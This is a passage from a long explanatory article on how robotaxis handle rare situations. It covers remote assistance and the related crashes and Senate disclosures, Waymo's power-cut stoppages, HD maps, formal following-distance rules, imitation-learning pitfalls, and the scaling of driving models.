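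By July 2026, Tesla had reported three crashes that happened while remote operators were driving its cars. In July 2025, an employee on board a car in Austin asked for help, and ArenaEV reports that the remote operator accelerated to 8 mph and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, an operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The third car hit a pole or tree in Houston at 2 mph. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, says the filing classifies one of Tesla's new crashes as a remote-operator collision.

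These crashes were minor, but the fleet was tiny, with roughly 16 active Tesla robotaxis in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, according to a count cited by Electrek (2026). Tesla hasn't published how often its operators drive, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five teleoperator interventions in the crash reports released in November, though these may not have caused the crashes. Still, the cases show that handing a difficult scene to a human doesn't guarantee a good result. The operator has human common sense, but has to judge distances through cameras and can't feel the car touch the kerb.

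### What the companies told the Senate

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and his office published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His 14 questions included how often remote staff help, how often their input changes what the car does, and how long the signals take to travel. The main finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help. The table gives their answers on delay and remote driving.

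| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, with a worst case of 500 | No |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 for US centres, 250 for those abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | Worst case of 333 | No |

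Markey's office treats the variation in delays as a serious safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. When remote staff only advise the car, the time they take to understand the scene probably matters much more than the transmission delay. Waymo puts its average response at "a matter of seconds", and Koopman thinks a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer. Connecting to Waymo's agents in the Philippines adds a tenth of a second, which is small by comparison.

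About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objects that they have not passed an American driving test. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States. Markey's office has also announced that he wants NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation.

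The companies' refusal to say how often remote staff help their cars matters more for judging generalization. May Mobility says such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo calls its own figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but Waymo is conceding that the figures reveal something about how good its software is.

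### What staffing numbers can reveal

Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If every car was on the road and every agent was busy for the whole hour, each car could get at most 60 / 43 ≈ 1.4 minutes of attention per hour on average.

This rules out continuous supervision, since one agent can't watch 43 cars at once. However, it doesn't measure how much help the cars get. Agents spend some of their time waiting and some on tasks unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left a mess. The limit also rises when fewer cars are out, reaching 2.8 minutes per car-hour with half the fleet parked.

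A limit per mile avoids this last problem. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, and Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, so agents could give each mile at most 10.6 seconds on average. If a request takes 20 seconds of an agent's time, the staff could answer at most one every 1.9 miles. If agents spend only a tenth of their time on such requests, the limit falls to one every 19 miles, which is also consistent with the published numbers.

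Cruise is one of the few large operators to have disclosed how often its cars requested help. In November 2023, a month after the accident that ended its driverless service, the company said that its cars requested help about once every four to five miles, and that remote sessions took up 2% to 4% of driving time. Waymo's limit of 1.4 minutes per hour is 2.3% of the time, within that range. Waymo's cars may need far less help than Cruise's did, but the staffing figures alone aren't enough to show this.

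Waymo says that improvements to its software have materially reduced requests per mile, but it gives no numbers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This change could reflect fewer requests about obstacles, more requests of other kinds, or both. If all other requests remained as common as before, requests about obstacles fell by more than 99%. If the total number of requests stayed the same, the other kinds became more than nine times as common.

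The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reported intervening about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The office says the reason for the gap is unclear. The two counts may cover different events, because a car can receive advice without its software giving up control.

### Four conditions for useful help

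Koopman regards today's robotaxi as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and thinks its safety depends on four conditions. The car must detect when it needs help. The remote assistant must understand the situation, including anything relevant that happened before the request, such as the car passing a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant must also have enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. The company must keep assistants' mistakes rare, because the software may be unable to correct them.

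He overstates the point when he adds that every robotaxi incident in the news is, in a sense, a failure of one of these conditions. Some crashes develop in a second or two, and Waymo doesn't design its requests for remote help to avoid collisions. But the conditions do explain two well-documented failures.

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant made a mistake in one of a series of school-bus incidents in Austin. NTSB found that an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still extended. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

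Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so a Philippine licence is an unlikely explanation. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter either, because the bus was stopped with its signals on.

The office also says that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software will reject dangerous advice. It does, but only for advice about things the software can't determine itself. The software could delay the route with the cyclist because its sensors had detected the cyclist. It had no equally good check on the answer about the bus, because it had been unable to determine the state of the signals. Koopman gives the similar example of a car that requests help with the colour of a traffic light. If the assistant gets the colour wrong, the software can't be expected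 to find out in time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, a precaution from the company's early days that had worked in smaller power cuts.

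Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above normal, and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

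Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event". More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people collected the cars in the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand. It says that not all of the stops were at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary traffic.

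Even short requests can cause such a jam when many cars make them. If 70 agents each take 20 seconds per confirmation, they can answer 210 requests a minute. Suppose 500 cars each reach a new dark junction after a minute of driving and request confirmation every time. Even if the agents did nothing else, each car would get an answer only about every 2.4 minutes and would spend more than half its time waiting.

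Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that the software can use or reject, while Koopman argues that it is essential to safety. The power cut partly supports Koopman's view. According to Waymo, cars that had requested confirmation at a dark traffic signal waited until an agent answered. The waiting cars were probably safe from a crash, but they couldn't proceed without a person's help, and they got in other people's way.

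Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to free particular cars before others could move. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark an area as having a power cut. A signal that appears dark may be off, or the cameras may have missed its light. During a known power cut, the signal is much more likely to be off, so the car has less reason to request confirmation. This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake could also damage roads and the mobile network that carries the requests. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

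### Recognizing when to request help

Remote staff could handle rare situations that the software can't, but the software would first have to detect that it needs help. Detecting this is itself a generalization problem, because the software has to estimate its own reliability in situations that its training data didn't cover.

A network's confidence comes from the same training as its answers, so it can classify a road worker's stop sign as an ordinary one with near-total confidence, and nothing then triggers a request for remote help. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. When software misses a person entirely, it has no uncertain detection to send to a remote agent.

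Engineers can make the car request help at a lower level of doubt, but needless requests then rise quickly because real trouble is rare. Suppose the software would make 100 serious mistakes in a million decisions. A detector that catches 90 of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases sends about 10,000 needless requests along with the 90 necessary ones. The company has to pay people to answer them all, and an agent who finds nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100 may look less carefully at the next. If the engineers raise the threshold to reduce this work, the detector will probably miss more than the ten mistakes it already misses.

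The ten missed cases may also be the least familiar. Logged requests are useful for training, and Motional says it can turn the path plans its agents review into training data. But the requests come only from situations that the software rated as uncertain. Engineers have to find the mistakes it made with high confidence in other ways, such as through complaints, crash reports and videos from school buses.

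### What a useful disclosure would contain

Waymo has said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the power cut, but not how many of those crossings went ahead without an agent's answer. With that number, outsiders could calculate how often the software handled dark signals alone. The same two figures for lane closures, hand signals, emergency scenes and stopped school buses would show how wide a range of rare situations it can handle.

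The total number of requests per mile would be less informative. Waymo says its software contacts an agent even in some cases where it could confidently proceed, and usually resolves the question before the agent does, so the total overstates how much help the cars need. Markey asked a better question, how often human input changes the driving plan, but the companies did not answer it. A changed plan doesn't prove that the original would have failed, but engineers could test that by replaying the scene in simulation without the agent's answer.

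California already requires companies to report stoppage events, but Waymo normally claims confidentiality for them and released the December figures as an exception. It also objects that only an expert review of each stop can establish whether the car needed help. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 requests would largely solve this problem, because it would estimate the share in which help was necessary to within about three percentage points.

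Such figures would have to include failures in which the car never requested help. Otherwise a company could improve its record by making its software request help less often, and a fleet that drove into closed lanes without requesting help would appear more independent than one that stopped and requested it.

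## Maps, traffic rules and limited service areas

Some rare situations stay in one place. The stop sign for crossing jets at a naval air station is always in the same spot, so engineers who record it once have dealt with it for the whole fleet. Maps, hand-written rules and limits on where the cars go can take care of some rare situations before any car meets them, whereas remote staff help a car after it runs into difficulty.

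### What an HD map contains

According to Waymo (2020), its staff begin mapping by driving sensor-equipped cars down each street so that lidar can record it in 3D. They then add information such as lane lines, traffic signals and speed limits, and test the map before the fleet receives it. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2022) reports that the maps Waymo has released to researchers also include speed bumps and show which lane each stop sign applies to.

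To use the map, the car must find its position on it. *Many different approaches to Robocar Mapping* describes how Google's cars did this with a stored lidar picture of the road surface, which showed cracks and repairs by day or night. The software looked for the position where the live scan matched the picture. Other systems match poles, signs, kerbs and buildings. The first method fails when fresh snow hides the road surface. Heavy snow also makes the second method harder because it changes the shapes of objects.

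Once the car has located itself on the map, it can look up some things that are hard to perceive. Its cameras often can't see a stop sign that faces a side street, but the sign is on the map. The software can therefore predict that a car on the side street will stop, and react early if that car is approaching too fast. Shops with roller shutters and lowered kerbs can look like driveways, so the map records which openings are actually driveways. San Francisco has "Safety Zones" where drivers may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph unless otherwise posted, and Waymo stores those zones as a layer of the map.

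The mapping drives also uncover local oddities. In Los Angeles, Waymo's staff found hundreds of mannequins outside Fashion District shops. Software could mistake them for pedestrians about to cross. Having found them, the engineers could prepare the software for them. That is good engineering, but it means nobody will learn how the cars would have handled the mannequins without preparation.

### When the road has changed

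Lambert and Hays measured how quickly maps go out of date, using five months of data from an automated fleet in six American cities. They divided the streets into squares 30 metres across and looked for changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings. About 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. A car had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of finding a change in any given square, or one changed square every 340 miles.

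At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would pass about 12,000 changed squares. Most of these would be repeat visits to the same few places, so it helps a great deal if cars share what they find. Waymo's cars compare their sensor data with the map, and when they detect a change they can reroute and alert the rest of the fleet. They also upload data on permanent changes, which the mapping team sometimes checks before the fleet gets the update. Ideally, only the first car to reach a change encounters it without warning. Cheaper equipment can also help detect changes. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) describes a system that finds changed traffic signs in dashcam videos.

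Detecting a change is difficult. Real changes are so rare that Lambert and Hays had to train their networks mostly on artificial ones, made by altering correct maps, and the networks did noticeably worse on real changes. They also warn that software that assumes its map is correct can make confident errors. A safer approach is to use an old map as a hint. *Mind the map!* (2023) uses networks that draw the current road from sensor data and a deliberately damaged map, in one case with half the crossings and lane dividers missing.

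Lambert and Hays studied only permanent changes and propose leaving temporary ones, such as cones and closed lanes, to the car's perception software. Temporary changes are far more common in cities. They are the part of the long tail that maps help with least, and they include the freeway closures that Waymo's cars kept entering.

### Rules that engineers write by hand

Traffic law is an obvious candidate for hand-written rules. A planner can discard every path that breaks a law, or penalize such paths so that it is less likely to choose them. Developers can also use rules to check a plan proposed by a trained network.

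In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, set out a well-known group of safety checks called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and it must take care where visibility is limited and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

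The rule about hitting from behind leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front, at speed u, suddenly brakes as hard as B. The car behind, at speed v, takes a time ρ to respond, and at worst it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. It needs enough room for its own stopping distance minus that of the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

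If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The paper leaves the values of ρ, a, b and B to regulators, so the ones here are only illustrative. Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres,

or a gap of about two seconds. If the gap becomes shorter, the check overrides the planner: once the response time is over, the car must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, as long as that one doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The software can run the calculation for each nearby car separately and obey the strictest result.

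The formula is attractive for rare events because it applies whether the car in front brakes for a dog, a sofa or a crossing jet. Koopman's second car needs this kind of wide-ranging fix. But the formula works only if the perception software has detected the car in front and measured its speed correctly.

The safe following distance also depends on the assumed braking values. In this example, a car needs 65 metres if it allows for the car in front stopping instantly. It needs 206 metres if it is on ice and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared while the car in front is on dry road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that using a single worst-case distance for all conditions would produce a car that nobody wants to use. It proposes dividing the operational design domain into many small regions and proving safety within each. The car would then have to detect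 which region it is in, so part of the problem would still be one of perception.

Even simple rules need exceptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with the principle that the driver behind is to blame for a rear-end crash, then immediately give an exception in which a car rolls backwards down a hill and hits the car behind it.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line. A car that never crosses the line waits until the van leaves, while most people check for oncoming traffic and go round. Engineers could allow the car to cross when the van is parked and the other lane is clear, but the software must then judge whether the van is parked or just queuing for a traffic light, and whether the driver is about to pull out. If a child runs out from behind the van, RSS's last rule may even require the car to swerve over the line. A strict traffic rule against crossing was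 meant to avoid such judgements, and each exception makes some of them necessary again.

### Opening a new city

In California, regulators approve the area in which Waymo may operate, and the company then chooses how much of it to serve. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, describes an operational design domain that covers all road types, speed limits and hours, as well as rain and fog, and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. On paper, the main limit was geographic, at least until the state barred the cars from freeways. Waymo can restrict its cars further at any time, for instance in certain weather or around certain road features.

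On 21 November 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles greatly enlarged that boundary. Before then, Waymo could operate on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The new area covers the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. The Public Utilities Commission gave its approval in August 2026, but Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). A permit for Sacramento therefore doesn't show that the cars can already drive there. Outsiders also can't tell whether Waymo leaves out a district because it is hard to drive in or because few people would pay for rides.

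Before Waymo's cars drive in a new area, its staff study local laws and habits and update the software. They validate the system before any car there drives without a person at the wheel. In general, Waymo tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and it tests some railway crossings individually.

San Diego shows roughly how long this takes. *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego* (Aere, 2026), published in July, includes a photograph of a Waymo on a street there on 16 January and reports that the cars would soon drive with nobody at the wheel. The first members of the public rode on 1 September (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026), and Waymo announced that anyone could hail a car from 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). A month later, Waymo enlarged the service area by 80% (The Korea Daily,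 *Waymo San Diego*, 2026).

Waymo took about three years in Phoenix to go from its first tests with an empty driver's seat to a service open to everyone, but only about three months in San Diego. This fits Waymo's statement in the filing that its technology is "highly transferable", but practice at mapping and validating cities would also shorten the process. A better measure of transfer would be how often safety drivers took over in the first weeks in San Diego, before engineers had adjusted anything for the city, but the filing doesn't include that figure.

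### Driving without an HD map

Tesla, the British company Wayve and several Chinese makers of driver-assistance systems aim to drive without prebuilt HD maps. In research on "mapless driving", such as *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025), the software builds a map from sensor data as the car moves. This avoids the cost of surveying every street, and the map can't be months out of date. But as Lambert and Hays note, the car cannot map what a parked lorry hides. Mobileye's 2017 paper proposed a compromise, building HD maps from small amounts of data that many cars send in, and argued that adding a city should cost almost nothing.

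Most mapless driving on public roads is supervised. A Level 2 feature that drivers can switch on in any town has to handle a wide range of streets, but a driver must supervise it, and Tesla's driverless fleet is still small. Waymo's cars have driven reliably without a driver on streets that its staff prepared for in advance. Neither Waymo's record nor that of mapless driving shows that a car can drive reliably without a driver on streets where no such preparation has been done.

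Researchers have tested planners in unfamiliar cities, often with nuScenes, a public set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard test trains and scores models on both cities, so it reveals little about how they perform in new ones. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a planner on Boston alone. On average, its planned path was 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The collision rate of its plans rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Letting the model adapt during the test reversed 10% to 36% of the increase in path error. *RoCA* (2025) reports an error of only 0.54 metres for the same planner when moved from Boston to Singapore, so the measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on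 how a study trains and scores the planner.

Those tests compare plans with a recording, so a mistake has no consequences. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a simulator in which the car's actions change what happens next. A driving policy trained on human driving in Boston reached its goal in 42% of nine-second scenes from Singapore. The researchers then trained copies of it together on Singapore's lane map, with local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. The policy gained a point for reaching the goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a further penalty kept it close to its original human-like style. Its success rate rose to over 90%.

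This suggests that much of the difference between the two cities is in road layout, which a map can supply. However, the simulator gave the software the positions of nearby vehicles and lanes, so the experiment did not test perception. The simulated traffic also consisted of copies of one driver, so it contained few surprises. Wang and colleagues also report that Wayve's large models can transfer directly to cities that resemble their training data, but cities with distinctly different traffic still require local driving data.

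Studies that remove map input have produced mixed results. In *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025), removing the HD map cut one model's success rate by 7%. The planner in *PlanT 2.0* (2025) did slightly better without its coarser map, probably because the simulator's roads vary so little that a car can often drive without information about them. A model trained with a map may also do worse when the map is removed than a model trained without one.

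In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a driving planner's cameras with stored impressions from earlier drives past the same spot. The planner also received its current speed, acceleration and navigation command. It scored 91.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a widely used test, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. Familiarity with a place evidently helps a lot in ordinary traffic, at least over the four seconds that each NAVSIM plan covers. The planner couldn't see other cars, so it drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense. Its score fell much further on two tests in which the drive unfolds step by step.

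### Crutch or local knowledge

Waymo compares its maps to the memory of someone who has driven the same road hundreds of times and can concentrate on what moves. The comparison is partly fair, because local drivers do remember which lane ends and where buses stop, and relying on that memory doesn't make them worse drivers. But most of them could also drive in an unfamiliar city on the first day, though more slowly and with some wrong turns. Waymo has published no comparable test of its cars on unmapped streets, so it is unclear how well they would drive without maps.

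Some evidence suggests that driving software can come to depend on a map. *D2HDMap* (2026) examined networks that draw the lanes around a car with the help of an older map. Networks trained with a full HD map did much worse without it, probably because they had memorized the "answer key" instead of learning to work out the lanes from the cameras. The drop was smaller for networks trained with only the usual paths of cars.

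A map can also be a valuable backup if cameras fail. *ReSMap* (2026) combines camera and satellite images, and with every camera switched off it still mapped the road about as accurately as a leading camera-only system with working cameras. Such a map could guide a car for the few seconds it takes to stop. But the satellite image shows the road as it was on the day it was taken, so it doesn't include traffic cones put out since then.

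Maps are a sensible form of memory for safety, provided the car can still drive when they are wrong. To the extent that it can't, it depends on them too much, and the closed-lane incidents suggest that this is sometimes true of Waymo's cars. In either case, driving well on a mapped street is weak evidence of generalization, because staff have already solved part of the problem there.

Hand-written rules apply more widely than map entries. An entry for one Safety Zone in San Francisco is useless in San Diego, while the following-distance formula applies on any road, even an unmapped one. But the people who derived the formula did the generalizing. Their understanding of braking is much of the reason a car keeps a safe distance from a kind of vehicle it has never encountered.

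## How driving models learn and what more data buys

A driving model has to learn from examples wherever engineers haven't written a rule. Most of these examples are recordings of people driving competently through ordinary traffic. They contain little about how to recover from a mistake, and even less about rare situations.

### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded human driving, which is how ALVINN learned to steer. Each example pairs a situation s with the action a that the driver took in it. The model π proposes its own action, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over N examples:

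L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ).

Here ℓ measures how far the proposal is from what the driver did, for example as the distance between the two paths. The driver's next move serves as the label, so nobody has to label the recordings by hand.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why a low loss doesn't guarantee good driving. All N situations arose while a competent person was driving. Once the model drives, its actions determine which situations come next. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the camera image may resemble nothing in the recordings. The model is then more likely to make another mistake, and the car may drift further.

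Let ε be the chance of a mistake per decision in the situations human drivers get into, and T the number of decisions in a drive. If mistakes had no after-effects, the model would make Tε of them on average. In the worst case, a mistake spoils every decision after it. There are T occasions for a first mistake and at most T decisions for it to spoil, so if a bad decision costs at most 1,

extra cost ≤ T²ε.

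Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in 100,000. Over one minute, Tε is 0.006 and the bound is 3.6. Over ten minutes, Tε is 0.06 and the bound is 360. Errors do add up this fast in some problems, so nobody can tighten the bound in general. But a real car that drifts a little can often steer back.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). Engineers train a model on expert driving, then let it drive. An expert gives the right action for each situation the model got into. The engineers add these corrections to the data, retrain and repeat. After enough rounds, the extra penalty grows only as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the model itself gets into. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert drives from then on.

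If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. Otherwise, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Corrections therefore help least with mistakes that are hard to undo. Drifting from the middle of a lane is easy to correct, but a car that has already passed the cones into a closed freeway lane may have no good way back.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where mistakes harm no one. On the road, developers can't let a half-trained model make dangerous mistakes just to collect corrections. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a related procedure for cars that already drive well. Software called the Critic flags poor driving on the fleet's trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives, retrains the model on them and tests it in simulation. This procedure corrects only the flagged driving, whereas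 DAgger's expert corrects every situation the model visits.

### Learning the wrong cue

A model can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks that learn to drive from images. One receives the whole view, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. The second network has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

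De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't. But when the two drove, the network with the path averaged 2.9 interventions and 6.5 collisions, compared with 1.3 and 3.4 for the other. The collision counts varied a lot, but other driving studies had also found that adding history made driving worse.

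*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a common form of this problem, in which the misleading cue is the previous action. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a model that repeats its last action nearly always matches the recorded driver. It is wrong when the action has to change, such as when a line of cones appears. Rare situations often require such a change, so this shortcut probably does the most harm in situations with the fewest training examples.

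Recordings alone generally can't show which cue is the cause. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any combination of its inputs hidden. They then either let it drive with different combinations to see which works best, or ask an expert about situations where the combinations lead to different actions. Like DAgger, both methods need information beyond the original recordings.

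### Current designs

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical end-to-end planner, built at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and partner institutions. It merges camera and lidar data into an overhead map of learned features. Separate branches use this map to predict lanes, objects, the movement of other road users and the car's own path over the next six seconds. The planner learns about the world only from its driving data.

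In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) started instead from a small version of Google's Gemini, a language model that also accepts images. EMMA, a Waymo research model, takes camera images and text that gives a route instruction, such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions. It outputs a list of coordinates for the car to follow, also as text. Like other language models, it learns by predicting the next piece of text, with the recorded path as the right answer.

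EMMA can also write a rationale that lists the objects that matter, what they are doing and a broad decision such as keeping a low speed. This improved its planning by up to 6.7% in open-loop tests, which compare a plan with a recording. A general description of the scene did not help. Planning was about as good whether the rationale came before or after the path, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from learning to produce the rationale during training, not from having it available when planning.

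EMMA can't use lidar or radar, which limits its spatial accuracy, and it needs more computing power than conventional models. Waymo's current foundation model therefore gives the language model a smaller role. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around. The full model is too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce its behaviour.

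Vision-language-action models extend a vision-language model so that it outputs actions. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that writes a short explanation before it plans. To create examples, a labeller picks a moment about half a second before a recorded car changes its behaviour. The labeller marks possible causes using only the two seconds before that moment, so that the explanation can't cite anything that hadn't happened yet. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, chooses the car's decision from a fixed list and writes a sentence linking cause and decision. Language models label most of the data in a similar way.

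Alpamayo-R1 first learns to output paths, then to imitate the explanations together with the paths. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for good explanations, good paths and agreement between the two. In closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only planned paths.

| Model | Sensors | Role of the language model |
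|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' planner | Cameras, lidar | None |
| EMMA | Cameras | Does all the driving tasks, with text as output |
| Waymo's current model | Cameras, lidar, radar | Adds information about unusual scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Cameras | Writes an explanation, which a separate decoder uses to plan the path |

Such models often don't act on their explanations. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared the steering and acceleration that ten models described with those in their planned paths. Depending on the model, at least one action didn't match in 50% to 97% of rare scenes. Alpamayo 2, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, planned the best paths, but they fully matched its explanations in only 14% of scenes, although on average a little over half of its stated actions matched. Replacing the explanations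 with nonsense only weakly affected the models' planning, so a sensible explanation is poor evidence of why a car did something.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, a developer of driverless trucks, are building end-to-end models, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because the standards it recommends favour companies with years of testing. The companies' designs may be more similar than the dispute suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Waymo's EMMA model resembles Tesla's and Wayve's descriptions of their own systems.

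Waymo's main safeguard against a bad plan is a separate layer that checks every proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this layer applies physical limits and traffic law. It should stop a path that leads into a detected lorry, but it may not stop one into a closed lane if the software hasn't recognized the closure, because that path may look physically safe and legal. Waymo described this layer and the language model in December 2025, and its cars drove into closed lanes the following spring.

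### What a tenfold increase in data buys

A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's error and its size, data or computing power. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of scaling laws for driving, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The drivers covered 5.6 million miles, a distance Waymo's fleet now drives in about ten days. The researchers trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters to predict the movements of eight road users over 11 seconds. The models received positions, lane lines and traffic light states, not camera images.

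With computing power C, the loss of the best model followed

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞,

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computing doesn't lower. The floor may be the true unpredictability of traffic, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it comes mainly from limited data, overlapping examples and the simple inputs. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, so ten times the computing calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. At equal computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. One possible reason is that much of that data is uneventful, since cars mostly drive straight ahead.

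Zheng and colleagues measured what more data alone achieves. They trained their planner on between 10,000 and 4 million short recordings, the largest set being about 30,000 hours. Its average path error fell in proportion to X^−0.188, where X is the number of recordings. Ten times the data therefore multiplies the error by

10^−0.188 ≈ 0.65,

a cut of 35%. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 hours would reduce an error of 1 metre to 65 centimetres, and 3 million hours would reduce it to 42. Halving the error takes 40 times the data. Cutting it by 90% would take about 200,000 times as much, if the law held that far beyond the range they tested.

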